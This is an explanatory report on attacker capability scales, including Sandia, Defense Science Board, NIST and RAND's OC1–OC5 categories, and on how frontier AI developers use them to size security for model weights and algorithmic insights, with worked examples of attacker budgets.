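# Threat actor tiers and attacker capability models for frontier AI developers

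## What attacker tiers are and the scales that came before AI

An attacker tier is a rank on a scale that sorts attackers by capability. Amateurs running downloaded programs are at the bottom, and the few state services that can spend years and very large sums on one target are at the top. Security analysts use the tiers to decide how much protection something needs and which attackers it must stop. Military planners, power companies and nuclear regulators worked this way long before anyone thought of an AI model as something to steal. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability, have since adopted the method.

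A threat actor is a person, group or state that attacks or might attack, and an operation is one organised attempt against one target. The same actor can run very different operations. An intelligence service, for example, can send out thousands of crude emails and also spend three years on a single laboratory. Most older scales rank actors, but RAND, an American research institute, ranks operations against AI developers in five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5). Each category has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), which is the protection needed to withstand operations in that category.

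### Why defenders rank attackers

No organisation can defend equally against every attacker. Asking staff for a second proof of identity at login stops many amateurs and costs little. Catching an engineer who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service takes background checks, staff monitoring and strict access limits, all of which slow work down. A defender therefore has to choose which attackers to design against, and needs a way to state that choice.

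Lists of known attacker groups go out of date. Security firms each invent their own names for the groups. Some call one Russian group APT28 and others call it Fancy Bear, while Microsoft changed its own name for the group from Strontium to Forest Blizzard in 2023. Finding out who carried out an intrusion, known as attribution, can take years. It cannot start until somebody notices the intrusion, and the dwell time (the gap between an intruder's entry and its discovery) may be months. Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007), in *Categorizing Threat*, describe studying whichever group is in the news as chasing the "threat of the day". They argue that defences built around levels of ability cover many groups at once, including groups nobody has heard of yet.

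Secrecy was a second reason for creating attacker scales. Governments classify most of what they know about the strongest attackers, so a power company cannot use that information to plan its defenses. With an agreed scale, an intelligence analyst can tell the company to expect a Level 3 attacker without naming anyone.

### What an AI developer protects, and from what

A frontier developer has three kinds of asset, each vulnerable in different ways. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's limits. They are stored as a file, so a single theft is enough, and it can't be undone. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how for building better models. They are held in code, documents and people's heads, so an employee can leave with them without copying anything. The working systems are the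 computers, software and accounts used to train and run the models, and an attacker may want to disrupt them, tamper with them or use them for free. A rival can also get some of the value of the weights without breaking in, through distillation, which means training its own model on outputs it collects from the developer's model as a customer.

A threat model is a written account of what the developer protects, who might attack it, which routes they could use, and what the account leaves out. Analysts call each route, such as a stolen password or a bribed employee, an attack vector.

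The question of whom to defend against has three parts. Capability is what an attacker can do with its skills, people, money and time. Intent is what it wants and how much risk it will accept. Opportunity is the opening that the target or the circumstances offer, such as an unpatched server or a contractor in debt. An attack needs all three. A friendly government's spy service may have ample capability to rob an AI company but little wish to, while a fired engineer may have the wish and a login that still works but only modest skill. The people who build attacker scales have mostly focused on capability, which leaves traces that analysts can study, but they disagree about which traces to measure.

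### Sandia: measure many attributes

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also tests the security of civilian systems, at first ranked attackers by names such as "Hackers", "Cyber Terrorist" and "Foreign Intelligence". Sandia Corporation's *Analyze Risk Associated with the Target Metrics* (2008), a set of training slides, criticizes these labels for lacking structure and definition. *Generic Threat Profiles* (Duggan, 2005) replaced them with six categories based on seven characteristics. Duggan deliberately left out the names so that readers would compare facts with the table instead of relying on their idea of a "nation-state".

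The 2007 revision has eight levels. Three of its attributes describe commitment. Intensity is how much the attacker will risk: at the high setting it accepts deaths, at the medium setting prison, at the low setting neither. Stealth is the ability to keep the operation and the organisation secret, and time is how long the attacker can spend preparing. The remaining attributes describe resources: the number of technical personnel, knowledge of computers ("cyber"), knowledge of physical systems ("kinetic"), and access, meaning the ability to place someone inside a restricted system. Six of the eight rows look like this:

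| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Cyber knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
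| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

An analyst assigns an attacker to the level whose row the attacker most resembles. Neighbouring rows differ in at least three cells, which should make ties rare. Duggan and colleagues tested this method on Joseph Konopka, an American who recruited followers in a chat room and vandalised power and communications equipment, causing an estimated $2.5 million to $3 million in damage. They placed him at Level 6.

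The table leaves out funding. Duggan had measured it in 2005 in very broad bands, with low funding running up to thousands of dollars, medium up to hundreds of thousands, and high to many millions. In 2007 it became a "multiplier" outside the levels. The reasoning was that currencies change in value and that money works only through other attributes, sometimes strengthening one while weakening another. For example, a group that hires outside experts gains knowledge but becomes easier to detect. This is reasonable, but it leaves a defender with no way to match a Sandia level to a budget, which a company's management will often ask about.

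The matrix is based on professional judgement, as its makers state, and it is inconsistent in places. They describe the attributes as mutually independent, but also hold that attackers with more technical personnel will necessarily have greater intensity, knowledge and access. Level 7 breaks that rule, because it has tens of people who know less than the handful at Level 6. Ranking Level 6 as the more capable of the two gives skill more weight than numbers and patience, and a different analyst could reasonably reverse the order.

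Sandia's testers use the levels by breaking an attack into steps, rating the skill each step requires, and comparing those ratings with each attacker's skill. In the slides' example, a countermeasure raises the skill required for one step from 3 to 5. Attackers with skill below 5 can no longer take that path, so the defender can see which attackers the countermeasure stops.

### The Defense Science Board: measure what the attacker does with flaws

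In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which gives the Pentagon outside advice, ranked attackers by a single criterion, their relation to the vulnerabilities they exploit.

Attackers in Tiers I and II use flaws that are already public. Tier I runs other people's programs, while Tier II writes its own. Tiers III and IV find new flaws, called zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know of or has not fixed. Tier IV does this in organised, well-funded criminal or state teams. Tiers V and VI create flaws where none existed. A Tier V state tampers with a product during design, manufacture or shipping. A Tier VI state also uses the rest of its military and intelligence capabilities, including spies who bribe and blackmail, and close-access operations, which need someone physically near the target's people, devices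 or buildings. It can also run many such operations at once, which the task force treats as the main difference between the top two tiers.

Its main example is a Soviet operation that the Americans named GUNMAN. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen electric typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad contained a replacement metal bar that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Soviet agents could install the bars because the typewriters passed through Soviet customs. The Americans learned of the operation only through a tip from an allied service, and about 25 engineers then worked six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the modification.

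The task force concluded from cases like this that protecting every military system against the most advanced attackers is "neither feasible nor affordable". It recommended ordinary good practice against Tiers I and II, and plans for limiting the damage from Tiers III and IV, because repairing known flaws will not keep those attackers out. For the top tiers it recommended deterrence, backed by a small set of isolated forces, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds. An AI developer can't deter attackers with military force, so only the advice about isolating a small set of forces applies. It suggests guarding a few systems, such as those that hold the weights, far more heavily than the rest.

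The task force also reported that the Pentagon's own test teams invariably got into Pentagon networks using nothing above Tier II, at the low end of the scale.

### NIST, STIX, IEC 62443 and the nuclear rule

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* has assessors rate an attacker's capability, intent and targeting separately instead of assigning one overall rank. Each rating has five steps, from very low to very high. Targeting means how closely and persistently the attacker focuses on the particular organisation. The steps also have optional scores from 0 to 100, but "moderate" alone covers 21 to 79, so the scores are less precise than they look. The guide also defines the advanced persistent threat (APT), which in practice is a skilled, well-funded group, usually tied to a state, that stays inside a target for a long time and adapts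 as the defender responds.

*STIX v2.1* (2025), from the standards body OASIS Open, specifies a format that security teams use to exchange reports about attackers. It rates attackers' sophistication in seven steps: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. The top three repeat the Defense Science Board's descriptions of Tiers III, IV and V almost word for word. Unlike the Board's scale, STIX records skill separately from resources, because a skilled attacker may have little money and an unskilled one may have a crime syndicate's funding.

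Engineers who run factories and power grids use IEC 62443, a family of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its four security levels share the abbreviation SL with RAND's five, but the two sets do not correspond. Each IEC level is a grade of protection, defined by the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 4, as worded in *Security Lifecycles* from the industry alliance ISAGCA, covers attackers with sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and high motivation. Engineers divide a plant into zones and set a target level for each, so one site can have several. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* objects that levels defined by an attacker's skill are hard to compare with a company's other risks, and notes that many firms define theirs by consequence instead, beginning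 with mild inconvenience. The objection is fair, because a board weighing security against fire insurance needs to know what a failure would cost, and scales of attackers don't measure that.

In nuclear security, protecting against a defined attacker is a legal duty. The operator of a nuclear site must design and test its protection against a design basis threat, which is an official description of the adversary. The published American version describes a well-trained, armed force that may split into teams, have help from an insider, and use vehicle bombs or a cyber attack. The regulator keeps the detailed numbers secret. American rules also limit the duty, since a plant's owner does not have to build defences against an attack by an enemy state, which is the government's responsibility. None of the other scales assigns responsibility for the attackers a private company cannot stop.

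### One operation on three scales

The example developer is an invented company whose newest model cost $1 billion to train. Ten professional intruders spend six months trying to steal a copy of the model's weights. They exploit only published flaws, but they write their own tools to do it. They also bribe a contractor at one of the developer's suppliers, whose login gives them access to part of the network. They are willing to risk prison and know how to stay hidden, but being discovered would end the attempt.

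| Scale | Where the operation lands | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia matrix, 2007 | Level 4 of 8, just above the middle | Resemblance across seven attributes |
| Defense Science Board | Tier II by its flaws, Tier IV by its team, Tier VI by its bribe | The method the analyst takes as typical |
| NIST | Capability moderate, intent moderate, targeting very high | Three separate ratings |

The operation matches Level 4 of the Sandia matrix in five of seven cells. The exceptions are computer knowledge, which is practical with no research programme behind it, and physical knowledge, which is low. The operation matches Level 5 in four cells. The bribed contractor counts as medium access, which fills one cell and has no more weight than any other attribute.

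The Defense Science Board's tiers don't place this team clearly. Tier VI methods include bribery, but these ten people are not a state and cannot run dozens of operations at once. Most analysts would probably choose Tier IV, although that tier is meant for attackers who find new flaws, and the team found none. The scale works well for attacks through software, but a bribe removes the need for a software flaw. Bribing the contractor would not change the team's rating on the STIX scale, because paying someone is not a technical skill.

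NIST's ratings keep the most information. They show that a moderately capable attacker has specifically targeted this company through its suppliers, but the assessor has to decide how to combine two moderate ratings and one very high rating.

The choice matters because a developer that reads "Tier VI" may decide it cannot afford to stop such an operation. But the contractor's login opened only part of the network, and tighter permissions plus a second person's approval for any copying of weights would have made the bribe much less useful. Both measures cost far less than anything the task force had in mind for Tier VI.

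Older versions of a scale can also mislead. Ten professionals working for six months is five person-years of paid work, perhaps $1 million, which counts as high funding on Duggan's 2005 table, and recruiting an insider counts as high physical access. Yet Category IV matches the operation in the most cells, even though its funding and physical access are both low. Choosing a category by counting matches therefore hides the operation's high funding and physical access, the two facts a defender would most want to know.

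### Where ranking goes wrong

The most common mistake is to rank attackers by nationality or reputation. Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012), in *Cyber Threat Metrics*, warn that labels such as "nation states" or "script kiddies" reinforce what the analyst already believed about motives and resources. The IEC wording for Level 4 names no kind of actor, but the summary table in *IEC 62443 Standard*, a page by the vendor Schneider Electric, puts "Nation State" beside Level 4 and "Hacktivist, Terrorist" beside Level 3. A reader of that table could miss that governments also use simple methods, such as exploiting a weak password. The Defense Science Board observed that top actors use the least sophisticated method that will work, hide among ordinary attacks, and save their best techniques for when they need them. It added that states lend abilities to outside groups acting for them, so an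 attacker's own rank may understate what it can do.

Reputation can also push a rank too high. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, floods of traffic knocked out the websites of its ministries, banks and newspapers. Duggan and colleagues assumed that a single organisation was responsible and placed it between Levels 1 and 3. They knew that many of the attacks came from ordinary computers, partly because someone had posted instructions on Russian-language sites, and they conceded that if there were several attackers, each would need its own assessment. Nobody ever tied the attacks to a state. The high rank came as much from the scale of the disruption and the suspicion of Moscow as from any skill the attackers showed.

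Mateski and colleagues found another limit of the Sandia matrix when they compared it with Cyber Prep, a method from the research organisation MITRE that rates capability, intent and targeting separately, much as NIST does. Cyber Prep can describe an attacker with high capability and little interest in the target, but the matrix has no row for one because its levels of commitment and resources mostly rise together.

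An attacker's tier describes what it could do. It doesn't show how often the attacker tries or whether it cares about this target, and the other common mistake is to read a scale of ability as a scale of likelihood. Sandia's slides say an advantage of their step-by-step method is that it avoids the need to state a probability of attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the example developer faces 2,000 crude attempts a year, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching something valuable, and one elite operation every five years with a 50% chance of success. On average, the crude attempts succeed about once every two years and the elite operation about once every ten. If the elite operation takes the weights and the crude ones take a customer list, the rarer loss may still be the more important one to plan for. The developer can only work that out if it writes down separate estimates of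 ability, likelihood and damage.

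## The five categories used to rank attacks on AI developers

A team led by Sella Nevo set out the five operational capacity categories in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). AI companies had already begun to publish policies that promised stronger security for more capable models, often naming the attackers each model should withstand, but these policies contained no concrete security plans. General security frameworks did not provide them either, because they increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND considered that reasonable for a company whose failures hurt only itself. But when the public shares the damage, companies that claim to be safe from criminal gangs need to mean roughly the same thing by that claim.

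### The definitions

| Category and title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; better hackers trying one attack on everybody |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Lone professionals; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
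| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including hackers, spy handlers and break-in specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
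| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus everything in OC4 | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

Infrastructure means what the attacker already controls, such as servers and hacking tools. Access means a foothold inside the target.

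Each category covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team in the table, so three exceptional people with $50,000 could belong in OC3 if they could achieve about as much as ten experienced professionals. Each category also includes the capabilities of the ones below it, so an OC3 operation can do whatever an OC2 operation can.

The titles are only examples of who might run such an operation, and the definition takes precedence when the two conflict. A famous ransomware gang that sends the same crude email to a million strangers is running an OC2 operation at most, even though OC3's title includes "cybercrime syndicates."

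The ten intruders who attacked the example developer spent six months and perhaps $1 million, and bribed a supplier's contractor. They match OC3 in people, time and money. The bribe doesn't put them in a higher category, because they bought their access during the operation rather than starting with it. On the Defense Science Board's scale, the same facts pointed to three different tiers.

### What the budgets imply

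Dividing each budget by the work it pays for shows what kind of spending the figures can represent. These calculations assume six months for OC3 and three years for OC5, because "several months" and "years" are vague.

| Category | Person-years | Budget ceiling | Budget per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| OC4 | 100 × 1 = 100 | $10 million | $100,000 |
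| OC5 | 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 | $1 billion | about $333,000 |

OC4 has the least money per person per year of the three, although its people work for some of the world's leading intelligence services. The $100,000 would have to cover a specialist's pay, equipment and travel, plus a share of whatever the team buys. RAND uses $500,000 as an example price for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser, and five of those would use up a quarter of the OC4 budget. OC4 still has the least if an OC3 operation lasts nine months ($133,000) and an OC5 operation lasts five years ($200,000).

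The OC4 figure of $10 million makes sense only as spending on top of what a state already has. A state service that already employs the hackers, owns the servers and keeps a stock of unused software flaws pays only the extra cost of one more operation, which RAND warns is much lower than the full cost of building the ability. The $10 million therefore understates the full cost of a state attack. At OC3's rate, the same hundred people would cost $20 million, not counting the legal cover and interception systems, which a criminal group can't buy.

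RAND estimates that the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each were at the upper limit for OC4, 100 operations would take 10,000 people and $1 billion. That is plausible for the United States, which budgeted at least $3.7 billion for military cyber operations in 2020 and whose spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The public record doesn't show how many of the 231 were close to OC4 in size.

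### How the team scored the attacks

The team interviewed 32 people: six national security officials, six security experts from industry, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who used to work at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published cases, they listed 38 attack vectors in nine groups, ranging from stolen passwords and software flaws to supply chains, physical break-ins and the recruitment of staff. A vector went on the list if the team found a successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was emerging and likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

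Each vector then got a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each category. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only the ordinary protections of SL1. If the vector is a way of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the score is for a target that also has that defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

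The chance accounts for whether the weakness exists at the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. This explains some scores that look odd, such as the 1 for an armed break-in by OC3, a category that includes well-funded terrorists.

The experts gave estimates, commented on the team's tentative scores, and debated them at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. The team discarded estimates that known cases contradicted, and chose final scores that roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion, without using a formula. The scores can separate easy attacks from hard ones, but they are too rough for a company to rely much on the difference between a 3 and a 4.

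| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff into helping) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An amateur has about an even chance of having some success by tricking an ordinary company's staff. An intelligence agency on a routine operation has a 20–40% chance of reaching a computer network with no outside connection, which supports the Defense Science Board's advice to isolate a few critical systems. Isolation alone is a much weaker defense against a state's top-priority operation.

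### From scores to security levels

A security level has to stop most operations in its category, and it includes everything in the levels below. The wording for SL5 is weaker, and RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet reach it. The team put the defences against each attack vector into the lowest level whose matching category scored above 1 for that vector. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Defences against planted job applicants start at SL4. The experts then adjusted the results, partly to add overlapping layers in case one fails.

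The rule treats a 25% chance and a 95% chance alike, since both are above 1. Counting the rows of the full table both ways shows how the burden grows:

| Category | Vectors scoring above 1 | Vectors scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 0 |
| OC3 | 29 | 2 |
| OC4 | 37 | 9 |
| OC5 | 38 | 20 |

The number of attack vectors a company must defend against grows most between OC2 and OC3, where bribery, extortion and direct physical access to machines first appear. OC5 adds only one more vector to those at OC4, but attackers become better at using the others, and all five vectors that rely on recruiting, pressuring or placing people reach the top score. A company prepared for OC4 has defences against nearly every vector it would face at OC5, but each of them may be far too weak.

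Eight vectors are, by RAND's count, out of reach for OC1 to OC3 and feasible only above them:

- secretly weakening an encryption method or security product
- model extraction, or working out the weights by querying the model
- side-channel attacks, which read secrets from physical traces such as a computer's power use or the sound of its keyboard
- getting past locks, badges and other controls on entry
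- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- armed break-in
- getting an agent hired
- pressure through people with power over the company, such as investors

The table has nine rows that score 1 for all three lower categories. One is a military takeover, which scores 1 for OC4 and only 2 for OC5, so the team probably left it out of its count of eight. Most of the eight involve buildings, equipment or people, and an ordinary software security team may have nobody responsible for them.

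### Repeated attempts

"Out of reach" still allows up to a 20% chance of success per operation, and an attacker can try again. If each operation has a 10% chance, the chance that ten in a row all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. At 20% per operation, it is about 89%. The scoring rule gives both 10% and 20% a score of 1, and the matching security level would need no defence against the vector.

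The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, and attempts on a single company often aren't. If the 10% is the chance that the company has a particular hole, and any competent attacker would find it, then ten attempts succeed or fail together and the overall chance of a breach stays at 10%. If the attackers use different methods, or the company keeps replacing its software and opening new holes, the overall chance moves towards 65%. Repetition matters most for OC4, because the top states can run so many operations of that size, while OC5 operations are too rare for it to matter much.

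Most thefts require several steps, which lowers the attacker's odds. An attacker who must succeed at three steps in a row, each with a 70% chance, gets through about 34% of the time. RAND scored each attack vector separately and did not adjust for this, so a score is not the probability that a company loses its weights.

### Extending the scale to algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are harder to contain than weights because one researcher can explain some of them to another in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to cover them. It keeps the definitions of OC1 to OC5 and adds five separate security levels for insights, so a company could aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

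Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in May 2025 with twenty experts, ten in San Francisco and ten taking part remotely in their own time, and interviewed eight experts in more depth. They produced a list of 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including former employees, reading over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in conversation. The team describes the other 38 as inherited, but they differ from the 38 on the 2024 list. The new list has no entry for password guessing or distillation, and it has a separate entry for seduction, which the 2024 list did not.

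Several attack vectors are feasible even for OC1, including passwords and keys that staff leave exposed, misconfigured systems, social engineering, former employees, and tampering with the open-source software that a developer builds on. These rely mainly on the defender's mistakes, so an amateur needs little skill to exploit them. The experts worried most about human intelligence, including information that employees let slip at conferences or parties.

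The finding about exposed passwords, misconfiguration and social engineering agrees with the 2024 table, where all three already scored above 1 for OC1. But software tampering scored 1 for OC1 in 2024. This change may have happened because attacks on open-source software became easier, or because insights are easier to reach this way than weights. It may also come from the method. In 2026 the experts answered yes or no to whether a vector was feasible, and the team converted the totals to a five-point scale. If the scores follow the share of yes answers, a vector that everyone gives a 55% chance would score 5 in 2026 and 3 in 2024.

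Readers can't check how close any vector came to the cutoff, because the appendix that should list the full scores contains none. Only one of the 20 panelists listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the panel's view of how researchers share ideas came mostly from security specialists. The main finding is still believable, since it rests on ordinary carelessness that the 2024 experts had also noticed.

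### Objections and replies

OC3 oddly includes both a ten-person criminal team and a single disgruntled researcher. Asked about this in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said that both get past the outer defences, since the insider is already inside and the gang uses a zero-day. He said many of the same protections therefore work against both, and the cost of stopping either is of a similar order. SL3 includes the measures for both groups, even where they differ.

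That is a fair reason to budget for them together, but it puts insiders rather late. RAND notes that SL2 doesn't cover insiders and that they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. A company that works up the levels in order could spend years on outside hackers before it limits who can copy the weights. In Nevo's example, 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98% sure of each one. The chance that none of them steals is then 0.98^50, or about 36%. The risk depends mostly on how many people have access, which is not part of any category's definition.

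Experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower categories. Some told the team that SL3 was enough against everyone, while others said that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that known breaches clearly disprove the claim that standard good practice is enough, and that the opposite claim is slightly overstated because some states have failed to get information they wanted. Between the two, Nevo said, "there's still this huge uncertainty".

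There is little public evidence to settle the experts' disagreement. Companies see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks every year, but many national security experts told RAND that the great majority of major state attacks never become public. If they are right, the scores for OC4 and OC5 are probably too low, but outsiders cannot test this. Experts' opinions also vary with their professional background. In the 2026 study, some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential. A single score that averages two such groups may match nobody's opinion, and a published range would have been more informative for companies.

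A single scale also can't describe an attacker who is strong in one respect and weak in another. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes rating attackers separately on technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For example, a small extremist cell may have little money or equipment but deep knowledge and plenty of patience. On RAND's scale, its budget might suggest OC1 and its patience OC4 or OC5. Zhang is concerned with people who misuse models that anyone can download, so the ratings are for testing models, not for deciding how much security a company should buy.

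RAND's team knew that a single scale would leave out detail, but accepted this because companies and governments needed a common set of steps to match against increasingly capable models. They advise picking the category that fits best, then adjusting the defences where the expected attacker differs from it. Other researchers now use the scale too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends it for describing attackers, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses OC1 to OC3 in its models of cybercrime. The second paper defines OC2 more loosely, however, as one to three people with about $10,000, and drops the limit of several weeks. Anyone who uses the labels should therefore check which definition applies.

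The scores also date from 2024, and the team expected them to become outdated. They marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five of the AI-specific attacks, including distillation. The headcounts in the definitions are also outdated, because AI tools now let fewer people do the same work. The 2026 extension reprints the definitions unchanged, so OC3 still describes ten professionals working with 2024 tools.

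## What AI assets are worth to an attacker, and the budget that implies

RAND's categories set out the most each kind of operation can spend, but not whether anyone would spend that much on a particular company. An analyst judges that by estimating what the asset is worth to the attacker. This value can differ greatly from what the theft costs the developer, which still has its model afterwards. A stolen model is worth little to a thief who lacks the computers to run it.

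### Four measures of value

The cost of rebuilding the asset is the easiest to estimate. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted chips, energy, cloud rental and staff, and found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts current growth at 3.5 times a year. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, counting only hardware and energy. The example developer's $1 billion is therefore somewhat above the public estimates, though including staff costs would close part of the gap.

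The final training run is also a small part of what a model costs to develop. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The share was about 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. At OpenAI's ratio, a $1 billion run implies about $10 billion of research computing. Stealing the model saves much of that $10 billion for an attacker who would otherwise have to repeat the experiments, but closer to $1 billion for an experienced rival who already knows roughly what works.

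Months of lead matter more to a rival. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, a gap of roughly four months. Multiplying that gap by the thief's monthly research spending gives its value in dollars. Epoch AI lists $4.1 billion of research computing for Anthropic in 2025, or about $340 million a month, and $142 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, or about $16 million a month. Four months are worth about $1.4 billion at Anthropic's rate and $63 million at MiniMax's.

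A stolen model would usually earn a thief less than the developer's revenue suggests. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model, and had about $2 billion left after paying for the computers that served customers. A thief would have to find its own computers and customers, and hide where the model came from. MiniMax, which could sell openly, earned only $53 million in revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

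Harm and power have no market price. RAND notes that someone who steals a model's weights needs only its architecture and enough computing to run it, which in 2024 cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A group that could never train such a model could still use one. An analyst can sometimes estimate what that power is worth from the cost of getting the same ability another way. If a state spends $600 million a year on hacking and an unrestricted model could do a fifth of the work, a year's use is worth $120 million to that state. This method fails for a group that wants mass casualties, because its spending depends on how much money it has.

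| Attacker | Measure that matters most | What holds its spending down |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Months of lead | Prosecution, and cheaper ways to catch up |
| Criminal group | Income, mainly from ransom or a quick sale | Few means of running the model itself |
| Major state | Power, plus a lead for its own industry | Other uses for the same people and tools |
| Terrorist group | Harm | Its own funds |
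| Disgruntled employee | What a buyer would pay, or revenge | Fear of prison |

The four figures overlap, so an analyst shouldn't add them together. Lead, income and power measure what the attacker gains. Rebuilding cost limits the attacker's budget, because an attacker has no reason to pay more to steal a model than to make one. This limit doesn't apply if the attacker can't build the model or doesn't have time to.

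### Weights age, and insights need a user

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they lose value as other models catch up. A stolen insight is not a model the thief can run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models.

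The advantage gained by stealing a training method depends on how much training the thief does. A method that cuts the compute for a given result by 20% saves $200 million a year for a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on training, and $1 million for one that spends $5 million. A criminal gang that doesn't train models saves nothing, although it could sell the method. The advantage lasts until a better method replaces the stolen one or someone else discovers it independently, which may take weeks or years.

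Some insights also bring proportionally larger gains to users with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the exact ratios may not hold at full scale.

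Techniques applied after the main training are an exception, because they are often cheap and a small team can use them on a model that anyone can download. An attacker who steals a model's weights may also learn some of the methods used to produce them.

### The break-even rule

The most a rational attacker will spend is the chance of success times the asset's value on arrival, less the expected cost of getting caught:

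maximum budget = *p* × *V* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the asset's value when the attacker obtains it, and *c* is the chance of getting caught times the damage that would follow.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the example developer's weights, which cost $1 billion to train, would cost $500 million to rebuild after an eight-month operation. An attacker with a 20% chance of success would break even on a budget of $100 million, before accounting for the risk of getting caught. That is ten times the OC4 ceiling and a tenth of the OC5 ceiling. A 30% chance of getting caught, at a cost of $50 million in arrests, sanctions and ruined tools, would reduce the break-even budget by $15 million, to $85 million.

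The break-even budget is an upper limit, and a sensible attacker will usually spend much less. Suppose $10 million buys a 10% chance of getting the $500 million asset and $100 million buys a 20% chance. The smaller operation has an expected value of $50 million, five times its budget, while the larger one has an expected value of $100 million and only breaks even. The extra $90 million adds just $50 million of expected value, so an attacker who cares about profit picks the smaller, OC4-sized operation.

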